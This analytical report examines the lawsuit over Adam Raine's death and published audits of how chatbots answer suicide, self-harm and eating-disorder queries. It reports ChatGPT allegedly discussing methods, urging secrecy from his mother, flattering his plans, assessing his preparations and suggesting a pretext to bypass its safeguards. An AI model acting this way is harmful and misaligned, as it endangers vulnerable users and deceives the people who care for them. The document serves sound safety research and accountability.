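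Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and joyless, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but allegedly didn't suggest seeing a professional. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him he was not alone, then allegedly described such thoughts as a common source of comfort.

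The lawyers allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him in detail and only sometimes adding crisis resources. On March 10 he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation and, after he disclosed more, called it active suicidal ideation. He then reported four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. After the third, ChatGPT warned that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later it allegedly advised him not to confide in his mother. When he said he wanted to leave something out so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to.

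In April, ChatGPT allegedly discussed his plans with admiration, offered to help him write a note to his parents and helped him take alcohol without waking them. Early on April 11, he sent a photo of his preparations. ChatGPT allegedly assessed them and offered improvements, and he died within hours.

The complaint gives inconsistent dates for ChatGPT's offer to help with a note. Its introduction puts the offer five days before Adam Raine's death, but its chronology puts the same exchange on April 10. An investigator would need the right order to rerun the conversation.

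### The flags and the percentages

Edelson PC counted 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation system flagged for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence, including 23 above 90%. The other 196 scored 50% or lower, so many of the flags were weak. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

The lawyers present the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. But they also refer to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers, and they don't explain how they obtained the scores. They may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what an OpenAI classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems detected while he was alive.

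*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint for journalists, gives a second set of figures. The share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language reportedly rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. Over the same months, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 200 and then 300.

These percentages can't refer to the classifier's flags. At 200 chats a day, 11% would be 22 a day, or about 680 in March alone, but the classifier flagged only 377 messages in the whole record. The lawyers may have used a broader definition, such as a list of keywords, or treated his busiest days as typical. The rise is probably real, since the weekly flags also rose steeply. But without the definition, we can't conclude from the 17% figure that one message in six signalled danger.

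### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. In it, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reports that OpenAI counted these referrals over roughly nine months of use, although the complaint describes about seven months of regular use.

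The company also said that Adam had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Raines' own complaint supports this, quoting a message in which he says he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

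His history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, but it doesn't excuse the replies, because crisis safeguards exist to protect people with that history.

OpenAI's third argument is that Adam broke its terms of use. Gizmodo lists the alleged violations: he lacked a parent's permission, used ChatGPT for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age as 16, so the service may have had the information it needed to ask for a parent's permission. They also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext he used to bypass the safety measures. The logs would show who introduced the pretext, but in either case a safeguard that is so easy to bypass is weak protection for a suicidal teenager.

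In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objected that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added that by December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what would become public.

The amended complaint gives some support to this objection. In one exchange from March 21, the lawyers give only a short bracketed summary of a protective reply but quote the harmful reply that followed. In their chronology, they also cut ChatGPT's last reply short, leaving out a passage that asked Adam to talk before he did anything final. They quote that passage 15 pages later. The passage doesn't make the rest of the reply safe, but a clinician scoring the reply would need to see it.

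### Comparing the counts

The Washington Post's *74 suicide warnings* (2025) draws on the newspaper's own analysis of Adam's account data, which the family's attorneys supplied. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports the Post's finding that ChatGPT issued 74 warnings against suicide and mentioned one method 243 times.

| What was counted | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
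| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | Edelson PC |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | Edelson PC |
| Discussions of one method | 42 | Edelson PC |
| ChatGPT's mentions of the same method | 243 | The Washington Post |
| Warnings against suicide | 74 | The Washington Post |
| Referrals to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 | OpenAI, in its court filing, according to Carrier Management |

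The numbers conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and the Post's figure of 243 is nearly six times the lawyers' figure of 42. The lawyers therefore probably counted only Adam's messages, while the Post counted ChatGPT's. OpenAI's total includes suggestions to talk to a trusted person, which the Post may not have counted as warnings.

The lawyers use the six-to-one ratio to suggest that ChatGPT kept steering the conversation towards suicide. It may have, but the ratio is poor evidence for that. ChatGPT tends to write much longer messages than its users, and each time it recommends a suicide hotline, the hotline's name adds to the count.

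According to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, Adam's father also saw messages "again and again" in the chat encouraging Adam to contact a helpline. His account is strong evidence because it helps the company he is suing. The Post's count deserves some weight too, though its data came through one side's lawyers and apparently covered the chats, not how the service around them worked.

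### Detection without escalation

If OpenAI's systems produced the scores while Adam was alive, then detection worked for the 23 messages that a classifier scored above 90% confidence for self-harm. The Raines allege that no system ended a conversation, alerted his parents or required him to speak to a person. In that case, the failure would lie in how OpenAI had arranged to respond to the messages it detected.

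OpenAI introduced parental alerts and the option to nominate a trusted contact only after Adam Raine's death, so the escalation process may not have malfunctioned. Blocking the reply and reviewing the conversation internally may have been the only available responses to a high score. The logs would show whether either happened.

The lawyers say the final photo scored 0% for self-harm risk, yet ChatGPT's reply shows that the model understood what the photo was for once Adam had explained it. The classifier may have examined the image without the conversation. A lower threshold wouldn't have fixed that, because no useful threshold would catch a score of zero. OpenAI would have needed a classifier that assessed the image together with the chat, or a way for the model to raise an alarm.

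Edelson PC argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, but their examples only show that it could refuse a request while continuing the chat. In one, ChatGPT declines to provide a book's text, and in another it declines to create an image of a public figure and offers to help with something else. The examples are still damaging for OpenAI, because refusing requests for suicide methods would have prevented many of the worst replies in the complaint.

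The lawyers also cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This figure alone is a poor measure of how well the classifier finds people in danger. If 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI later estimated, a classifier that never flagged anyone would still classify 99.85% of users correctly.

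### Recognition by the model

The model could apparently recognize the danger in Adam's explicit messages. It named his suicidal ideation when he asked on March 10, and it warned him that his third attempt could kill him. If the model wrote most of the referrals, rather than the app adding them automatically, it could also identify what kind of help to suggest.

The autumn messages are harder to interpret. A teenager who reports numbness after two losses may be depressed or grieving. ChatGPT may have missed a warning sign when it offered to keep talking, or the offer may have been a reasonable first response. Investigators could test this by giving the same model those messages in a new chat and asking it to identify any concerns. They would also need replies to similar messages from other users for comparison.

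Even in April, ChatGPT may have lacked the narrower ability to judge urgency. Its last reply mentioned August 1 as the date Adam had given for his suicide, so the model may have recognized that he was suicidal but judged that the danger was months away. A photo of his preparations at 4:30 a.m. should have changed that judgment, and an investigator could check whether it did by asking the model how urgent the situation was. But misjudging the urgency wouldn't explain ChatGPT's offer to improve his preparations.

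The mention of August also weakens the lawyers' claim that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent in each new interaction. By their own account, ChatGPT referred back to his August date on the final night and said it knew what he was asking, so it answered despite having enough context.

### Long conversations or a general tendency?

In August 2025, OpenAI said that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade over long exchanges, which could explain why the record contains both referrals and harmful replies. Edelson PC calls this a distraction. It says ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange, and that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to drop a rule requiring refusal.

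Each side favors the cause that helps its case. OpenAI points to degradation, which sounds like a technical weakness, while the plaintiffs point to a dropped rule, which sounds like a choice. In their press summary, the plaintiffs' lawyers describe the amended complaint as changing the legal theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two causes, since the model could perform badly in first exchanges and get worse in long ones.

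The lawyers' evidence supports both possibilities. They cite the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published safety report on that model, in which GPT-4o scores 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. These scores suggest that GPT-4o could refuse such requests but often didn't after several turns. But the two tests may have used different questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of GPT-4o than the one Adam used.

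The March 21 exchange suggests that the safeguard could fail quickly. ChatGPT resisted a request and gave crisis resources, then complied after one more message. This didn't take hundreds of turns, although the model may already have had months of history from earlier chats.

That history could affect the replies by giving the model too much intimate material or, if shortened, too few warning signs. Memory was on by default, and the Raines allege that it let ChatGPT build a detailed profile of Adam and tailor its replies to him. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models include a note that ChatGPT may shorten very long conversations before passing them to the model, keeping the newest and most relevant parts.

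Sorting the replies by date and by their position within each chat could help separate these explanations. If the replies were safe at the start of every new chat and worsened as it continued, the length of the chat would be the leading explanation. If even the first replies in each chat worsened between January and April, memory or a change of model would be more likely. If the first replies were poor from the earliest chats, that would suggest a general disposition in the model.

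Sycophancy may also be part of that disposition. The complaint's best-known evidence for it is OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was explaining an update it released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may well have been sycophantic too, though the admission doesn't establish that.

### Did OpenAI's rules tell the model to do this?

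The Raines' most serious claim about the cause is that OpenAI weakened the protections in the Model Spec, its published specification for its models, in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The wording of the rules doesn't support much of this claim.

OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022, which preceded the Model Spec, told the model to refuse certain content. The passage the lawyers reproduce is about requests for "inappropriate content", which it defines as content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. TIME and the lawyers interpret the guidelines as an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, but a user who writes that they feel hopeless hasn't requested such content. OpenAI also says that from early 2023, more than a year before the alleged first change, it trained its models to respond to such users with supportive language.

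| Situation | July 2022 guidelines | May 2024 draft | February 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with self-harm | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | Never encourage or enable it | Never encourage or enable it |
| A user expresses suicidal thoughts | No instruction in the passage the Raines cite | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources | Similar but longer guidance, with advice to seek immediate help if danger is imminent |
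| The model might leave the conversation | No instruction in that passage | Don't change or quit the conversation | Never change or quit the conversation |

Both versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* use the same words to ban encouraging or enabling self-harm, and neither users nor developers can override the ban (OpenAI, 2024, 2025). The February 2025 revision includes an example in which a user asks about methods. The approved answer declines, expresses concern, recommends a crisis line and offers to keep listening. An answer that starts listing methods appears as a violation.

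In February, OpenAI moved the rule from a heading about hazardous information to one called "Take extra care in risky situations", outside the list of disallowed content. The absolute ban on enabling self-harm remained, as the amended complaint acknowledges. The lawyers' press summary treats the move as a downgrade to merely taking care and trying to prevent imminent harm, but the instruction to try to prevent imminent harm is a separate rule under the same heading.

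Edelson PC also argues that the rules contradicted each other, because the model had to stay in the conversation without reinforcing suicidal thoughts. Counselors routinely do both, and OpenAI's approved answer shows how a chatbot could. If the two instructions did conflict, the ban on enabling self-harm would take priority under the February version, because the instruction to stay is a default with lower authority.

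The other contradiction they allege depends on a quotation taken out of context. They say OpenAI required the model to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask what a user intended, which would prevent it from finding out whether a request was about suicide. In the February version, that restriction is part of the rule on illicit behavior and applies only if no other rule already prohibits the answer. Elsewhere, OpenAI told the model to consider context and the user's history. Adam had already reported several attempts, so the model had little need to ask what he intended.

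The worst alleged replies broke the rules under both versions. Giving technical help enabled self-harm. Advising Adam to hide his distress from his mother went against the February instruction to convey that people cared and could help. In its last reply, ChatGPT refused to give a reassurance that appears almost word for word in OpenAI's approved answer.

Other replies followed the rules, at least in part. ChatGPT acknowledged his feelings, avoided judgment and kept the conversation going, as OpenAI wanted. The lawyers describe this as a three-step pattern of acknowledging emotion, offering reassurance and continuing to engage, which they find in his final conversation. The pattern fits the excerpts reasonably well, but the reassurance in them amounts to approval of his reasons for dying, and the February guidance warns against normalizing harmful behavior.

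A good rule can have a bad effect in training. OpenAI intended the people who rate replies to use the Model Spec as a guide, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). If raters rewarded warmth and staying in the conversation in thousands of ordinary chats, but rarely saw a long crisis chat in which the model had to refuse, the model could learn to be warm and keep talking better than it learned to refuse, even though the rule requiring refusal is stronger. That disposition would come partly from the specification. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's rating instructions and training examples could confirm or refute it.

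OpenAI's February rules on self-harm and mental-health discussions gave no instructions for a user who returned night after night despite dozens of referrals, and they didn't mention age. A model following them perfectly might have given Adam another referral and kept talking. That would have been far better than the alleged replies, but it might not have brought anyone to help him.

### When the rules could have taken effect

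A new version of the Model Spec doesn't change a model that is already running. In May 2024, OpenAI called the document a first draft and said the company had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidance already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later. In February 2025, the company acknowledged that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

The lawyers nevertheless call the February revision "reprogramming" and link it to the sharp rise in Adam's use. Their own chronology makes that link doubtful. They allege that ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him by January, so the revision can't have started those conversations. It might have made them worse if OpenAI also updated the model around then, but Adam's worsening condition could equally explain why he wrote more.

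OpenAI (2025) dated the next version April 11, the day he died, so the February version was the current public one in his last weeks. It isn't clear which version, if any, had shaped the model he was using.

### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, an adult college student in Texas, also used ChatGPT for hours before his death. Citing court documents, PolitiFact reports that he too began by using it for homework, more than a year before Adam died. His family's claims about the chatbot are also untested.

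Comparing Raine with Shamblin is useful mainly for judging remedies. Parental alerts would not have covered Shamblin, who was an adult, and OpenAI can't respond to his family by arguing that he lacked parental permission. If the model failed him in the same way, the failure can also happen with adults, and better age checks would not fully solve the problem.

His last hours may also offer a clearer test of whether long conversations make the replies worse. Adam made his disclosures over months and many chats, so the effects of length, memory and model updates are hard to separate. With a single long session, investigators could restart the same model from several points in the conversation and see when its replies began to get worse.

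### What the full logs could settle

The best explanation of the evidence so far is that the model recognized Adam's explicit risk and often responded protectively, but also tended to go along with him, and that the service around it had no effective way to bring in a person. Missing capability is the weakest explanation for the replies, though it may explain why the final photo scored zero. How much the length of the conversations contributed is still unknown.

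The totals can't show how reliably ChatGPT protected him. If each of 100 referrals had been a reply to a different flagged message, they would cover about 27% of the 377, and the Post's 74 warnings about 20%. But some referrals were probably replies to messages that weren't flagged, and some flagged messages may not have needed a referral. Timing also matters, because a hundred referrals concentrated in January would mean something very different from a hundred spread evenly up to April 11. An investigator would have to match every disclosure with its reply and check whether referrals became rarer, shorter or easier to ignore over the months.

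Answering the remaining questions requires more than the chats. OpenAI would also have to disclose which versions of GPT-4o answered Adam Raine, what memory notes they received, when the classifier produced its scores and what each score triggered.

With that material, the March 21 exchange would be a good place to start. Investigators could restart the conversation just after ChatGPT's protective reply and generate the next reply 100 times with Adam's full history. They could then generate it another 100 times without the history, but with the same explicit signs of risk stated in one message. If the model stopped being protective about equally often in both, neither the long history nor the memory feature would be needed to explain the failure. If it did so mainly with the history, they could remove the memory notes next. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so these tests are possible only if the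 company has kept the right version.

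## Reading published audits of suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder queries

Outsiders can question a chatbot themselves, though they can't rerun Adam Raine's conversations. In an audit, researchers send a prepared set of messages to one or more chatbots, record the replies and score them against a standard. Unlike a lawsuit, an audit can include harmless questions and good replies, and other researchers can repeat it. News reports usually give only one percentage from an audit, which rarely shows why a chatbot failed.

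### How an audit's design limits its conclusions

The choice of prompts determines what an audit's percentage of harmful replies means. If researchers send 60 requests that they expect to be dangerous, the percentage shows how the chatbot handles those requests, not how often ordinary users get a harmful reply.

The wording also determines how much evidence of danger the model receives. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, asked several consumer chatbots about a suicidal friend, because teenagers often present their own troubles as a friend's. Good advice about the friend would look the same whether or not the chatbot had detected that the user might be the one at risk. The researchers found fuller replies in 2024 than in 2023, but they had also added two questions asking how to help, which may explain some of the improvement.

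Because replies vary, auditors often repeat each prompt. A hundred runs give a good estimate of how often a model answers one question in a certain way, but they don't add questions to the test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 directly answered 13.67% of the riskiest suicide questions in its test. The test had only six such questions, and nearly all of the direct answers were to one of them, which the model answered directly 81% of the time. If that question had been replaced with another, the rate might have been close to zero.

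Most large audits use an API, which lets researchers send thousands of messages automatically. The app's own instructions and protections are usually absent, so they can't have caused a bad reply, although the API provider may run its own filters. Auditors who use the app see what a user would see but can't tell which component caused a bad reply. RAND, an American research organization, compared apps with APIs in 2026.

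Experts often disagree about which replies are bad. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to professional principles rather than careless rating, and warns that averaging their labels erases those principles. For instance, if clinicians disagree about whether every sad user needs a helpline number, their average score may represent neither side.

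A detailed scoring guide can make labels more trustworthy. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used one to rate simulated conversations for VERA-MH, an automated suicide-risk test. Their agreement was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70, and a language model's ratings using the same guide mostly matched theirs. However, even a reliable label only identifies a bad reply and doesn't explain why the chatbot gave it.

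### The RAND study and direct responses

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND published one of the best-known audits in August 2025. They prepared 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated the risk each would suggest if a user asked it, from very low to very high. In October 2024 the researchers sent every question 100 times to each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to 404 Media, they used cloud platforms instead of the consumer apps.

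The researchers classified each of the 9,000 replies as direct or indirect. A direct response substantively answers the question, whether or not the answer is harmful. For example, if a user asks which state has the highest suicide rate, a chatbot that names Alaska has responded directly.

Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, summarize the results:

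| Clinicians' risk rating | Result |
|---|---|
| Very low | ChatGPT and Claude responded directly every time |
| Low, medium and high | The odds of a direct response did not differ significantly from those at very low risk |
| Very high | None of the three chatbots responded directly |

ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions about lethality, which the clinicians must have rated below very high risk. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) and Ortutay (2025) describe the chatbots as inconsistent at the risk levels between the extremes. That may be true, but the high-risk group contained only five questions, so the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that the models treated the three middle levels alike.

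The chatbots differed from one another much more clearly. Claude's odds of responding directly were about twice ChatGPT's (an adjusted odds ratio of 2.01), and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's (0.09). At these ratios, if ChatGPT answered half of a set of questions directly, Claude would answer about 67% directly and Gemini about 8%.

The rate of direct responses doesn't show that Gemini was the safest. A crisis referral can count as a direct response, because "call 988" answers a user who asks what someone with suicidal thoughts should do. A refusal counts as indirect, even if it leaves a frightened person with no help. The measure is most informative for questions that no chatbot should answer and least for requests for support.

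Stamatis and colleagues made this mistake when they repeated the RAND questions. GPT-5 responded directly 54.4% of the time, and their abstract includes that figure in a range for "harmful content". But more than half of those direct responses were to the nine questions clinicians rated low or very low risk. Ash, a mental-health support chatbot they compared with GPT-5, directly answered only 5.25% of the very-low-risk questions. Ash looks extremely safe by this measure partly because it seldom answered these harmless questions.

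The RAND results don't show why a chatbot refused a question. The model may have judged the risk correctly, or a cloud platform's filter may have intervened. PsyPost notes that keywords may have triggered some refusals, in which case a chatbot could refuse all the riskiest questions without assessing risk. Investigators could test this by putting the same keywords in harmless questions.

McBain recommended further training with feedback from clinicians. That would be a sensible remedy if the models tended to recognize the risk but respond badly anyway, but it might do little about a platform's filter. The study had no multi-turn conversations, so it can't show whether a chatbot that refuses at first would comply later. The results are also poor evidence about Adam Raine's chats, because he used GPT-4o and the study tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

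### The "Fake Friend" audit

In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, tried to measure harm itself. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, each assigned one theme: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or substance abuse. They wrote 20 prompts for each theme and held conversations of up to two hours. They also sent each of the 60 prompts to a version of GPT-4o 20 times through the API.

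The center's researchers labeled a reply harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behavior. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. Of the 400 API replies about suicide and self-harm, 176 (44%) were harmful, compared with 264 of the 400 (66%) about eating disorders. The widely reported overall rate of 53% also includes replies to the substance-abuse prompts.

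The center gives no separate rates for suicide and self-harm. Of the 20 prompts in that group, 12 are about self-harm, seven are about suicide and one covers both. The API's 44% rate could have occurred without any harmful replies to the seven suicide prompts, if 68% of replies to the other 13 were harmful. It therefore can't show how GPT-4o handled suicide questions in particular.

The eating-disorder prompts also range widely, from requests for dangerously restrictive diets or help with hiding disordered eating to a question about which foods relieve stress. None gives the user's age, and only one says that the user has an eating disorder. In the API test, the model received these prompts without the invented teenager's account, so it often had little evidence that the user was vulnerable. That lack of evidence excuses some ordinary diet advice, as it might have for Tessa if Conason had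 not mentioned her disorder, but not a diet that would be dangerous for almost anyone.

Whether an API reply was harmful depended mostly on the prompt. All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced them in 89% of 720 attempts. The other 24 prompts produced none in 480 attempts. GPT-4o apparently handled each request fairly consistently, but the audit can't show whether it failed to detect the danger in the 36 prompts or detected it and answered anyway.

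Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of conversations in the app and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity before giving detailed plans, according to PBS (2025). The warnings suggest that the model recognized some risk, which would make a missing capability a less likely explanation for the failures. But the model may add warnings to almost any reply about diets or drugs, whoever is asking. Sending it the same request with and without signs that the user has an eating disorder would show whether the warnings depend on the person.

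Vilcarino (2025) reports that Imran Ahmed, the center's chief executive, defended the method against the charge that the researchers had tricked the chatbot. The charge has some merit for the app conversations, where researchers reworded requests that ChatGPT had refused, but much less for the 53% figure, because the API test sent the listed prompts without rewording any that were refused.

A later audit by the center found that 53% of GPT-5's replies and 43% of GPT-4o's were harmful. Futurism reports that OpenAI objected, telling The Guardian that the researchers had used the API instead of ChatGPT and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October 2025. These are reasonable objections to using that audit as a test of the app. In *Fake Friend*, however, the app did worse than the API, giving harmful replies to 45 of the 60 prompts compared with 36, even though each prompt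 was sent to the API 20 times.

The center suggests that ChatGPT's system prompt may make the model more compliant. The app conversations also had earlier turns, default memory settings and researchers who persisted after a refusal, and any of these could explain the difference too.

In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate says the failure is "not a random bug" and attributes it to features that OpenAI deliberately designed to seem human. The same prompts failed repeatedly in the API tests, which supports the claim that the failure isn't random. But the researchers never tested a less humanlike version, so their results don't support the claim that these features caused it.

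### Another test of eating-disorder replies

Stamatis and colleagues also reused 10 of the center's prompts for each theme and ran each one 100 times on three GPT-5 models and Ash. A language model scored the replies, with no clinicians involved. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the comparison between products deserves more caution than the comparison between topics.

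| Model | Harmful replies about suicide and self-harm | Harmful replies about eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% |

All four models did worse on eating disorders, as GPT-4o had in the center's audit. Developers may have put more effort into training their models on suicide, or the eating-disorder prompts may resemble ordinary requests about food, which would make the danger harder to detect. The scoring may also be stricter for diet advice.

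When the researchers added one sentence to the prompts, GPT-5.1's rate of harmful eating-disorder replies rose from 58% to 83%, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. Without that sentence, GPT-5.1 evidently avoided a harmful reply in many cases where it gave one with the sentence added, so it was able to refuse in those cases. But the added sentence may have made the danger harder to recognize, so the result doesn't show that the model knowingly answered a dangerous request.

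Stamatis and colleagues also tested the GPT-5 models on an older set of plainly unsafe requests, some about eating disorders, and the models responded appropriately to nearly all of them. The same models can therefore look almost perfect or quite dangerous on this subject, depending on how obvious the risk in the prompts is, and an auditor who used only the older set would have missed the problem.

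Their most useful evidence about system design comes from 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80, but the conversational model had still recommended crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

The researchers recorded the classifier and the model separately, so they could see one part of the service compensate for another. The count of three remaining failures is a minimum because no clinician checked the conversations that the language model didn't flag. This part of the study didn't cover eating disorders.

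### Nine chatbots and simulated users

Single prompts can't show how a conversation goes wrong over time. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They created 30 profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, approval for a risky action or praise for an extreme mental state. None of the profiles represented an eating disorder.

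Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of 30 simulated users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations. It tried to draw out an unsafe reply but could not ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm. A conversation ended after 10 turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health measures, including overall concern, response to self-harm and encouragement of dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns.

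Weilnhammer and colleagues call the method clinically validated, and 27 doctors rated a sample of the replies. Their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between one doctor and another. That makes the automated judge about as good as another doctor from the group, but the doctors didn't agree very well with one another. None of the 10 who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The automated scores agreed better with those of Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, though he had helped write the profiles.

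Concern was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It generally rose as conversations went on. Replies were more likely to enable self-harm when simulated users with depression romanticized their distress. A mentally healthy simulated user with the same six aims got significantly safer replies, so the aims alone didn't cause the less safe replies.

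Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Since Claude models played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's original 3.02. They didn't repeat the whole audit this way, but they had GPT-5.2 rescore all the original conversations, and its scores largely matched Claude Opus 4.5's.

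Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. The analysis appears to treat Gemini 2.5 Flash as an older version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation. Comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 4.5, and GPT-4o with GPT-5, gives better evidence of change over time.

The researchers used the API, so changes to the companies' apps can't explain these improvements, but better capabilities or different training could. Grok's results suggest that greater general capability isn't enough, since Grok 4 was the more capable model but gave more concerning replies. Testing the older models with a short clinical protocol would help distinguish between these two explanations.

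Weilnhammer and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by changing single messages. They found the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations and restarted the conversation from around that point. In one experiment, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one and generated the reply again. The new replies were much safer, though a calmer message is easier to answer safely.

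In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer too, and a modest difference remained over five turns, averaging about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale. This suggests that one bad reply makes later ones more likely, and that the models could do somewhat better without retraining. However, the simulated user also responded to the safer reply, so the improvement may have come partly from a calmer user. The researchers could have separated the two effects by keeping the user's next message the same.

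### What the audits can separate

Inferring a cause by comparing results across audits is risky. Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and concluded that a chatbot's safety and effectiveness in suicide care depend mainly on clinical intent in its design, not on the underlying AI technology. In one of those studies, none of 29 commercial mental-health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis, while in another a clinically designed chatbot did well.

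But different researchers tested these chatbots in different ways. The developers of the clinically designed one had also fine-tuned its model, GPT-4, so its success can't be credited only to the system around the model.

Most audits of single replies can't show whether a failure came from the chatbot's disposition, a missing capability or the system's design, because they record what the chatbot wrote without varying any of these possible causes.

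| Audit | What the researchers measured | What they found | Can it separate the three causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Content and tone of replies about a suicidal friend in consumer chatbots | Fuller replies in 2024 than in 2023 | No. The chatbots and the set of questions both changed |
| McBain and colleagues at RAND | Whether replies to 30 suicide questions were direct | Direct at very low risk for two chatbots, never direct at very high risk, no clear distinction between | No. A refusal could come from the model or a filter, and a direct response could be appropriate |
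| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful replies from GPT-4o | 44% for suicide and self-harm, 66% for eating disorders | Only slightly. The API results show that failures don't require the app, but not whether the model missed the danger |
| Stamatis and colleagues, prompt tests | Direct and harmful replies from GPT-5 models and Ash | More harmful replies about eating disorders than about suicide and self-harm | Partly. The added sentence shows that GPT-5.1 could often avoid harm, but not whether it recognized the risk |
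| Stamatis and colleagues, real conversations | Crisis resources offered in 20,000 conversations with Ash | The model offered them in 77 of 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | Partly. The records separate the classifier from the model, but not disposition from capability |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behavior toward 30 simulated users over as many as 10 turns | Newer models were generally safer, and a safer reply improved later ones | Partly. The API excludes the apps, and changing one message shows the effect of context, but disposition and capability remain mixed |

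## Separating the model from the product around it

An auditor who can't see inside a company's app can still estimate what the app adds by sending the same questions to the app and, through an API, to the model it runs on. If nothing else differs, any gap between the two sets of replies comes from the app.

### The same questions by two routes

RAND researchers and their colleagues made this comparison in March 2026, in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They sent each of the 30 questions from RAND's earlier audit to five chatbots, 100 times through each chatbot's app and 100 times through an API, and collected 30,000 replies. The API models were GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout.

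For the apps, a program typed each question into a fresh browser session, with memory and personalization off wherever possible. A language model then labeled every reply as direct or not, without being given the chatbot or route it came from. Its labels matched those of human raters on 96% of a sample of 300, but on only 90% of the replies to high-risk questions.

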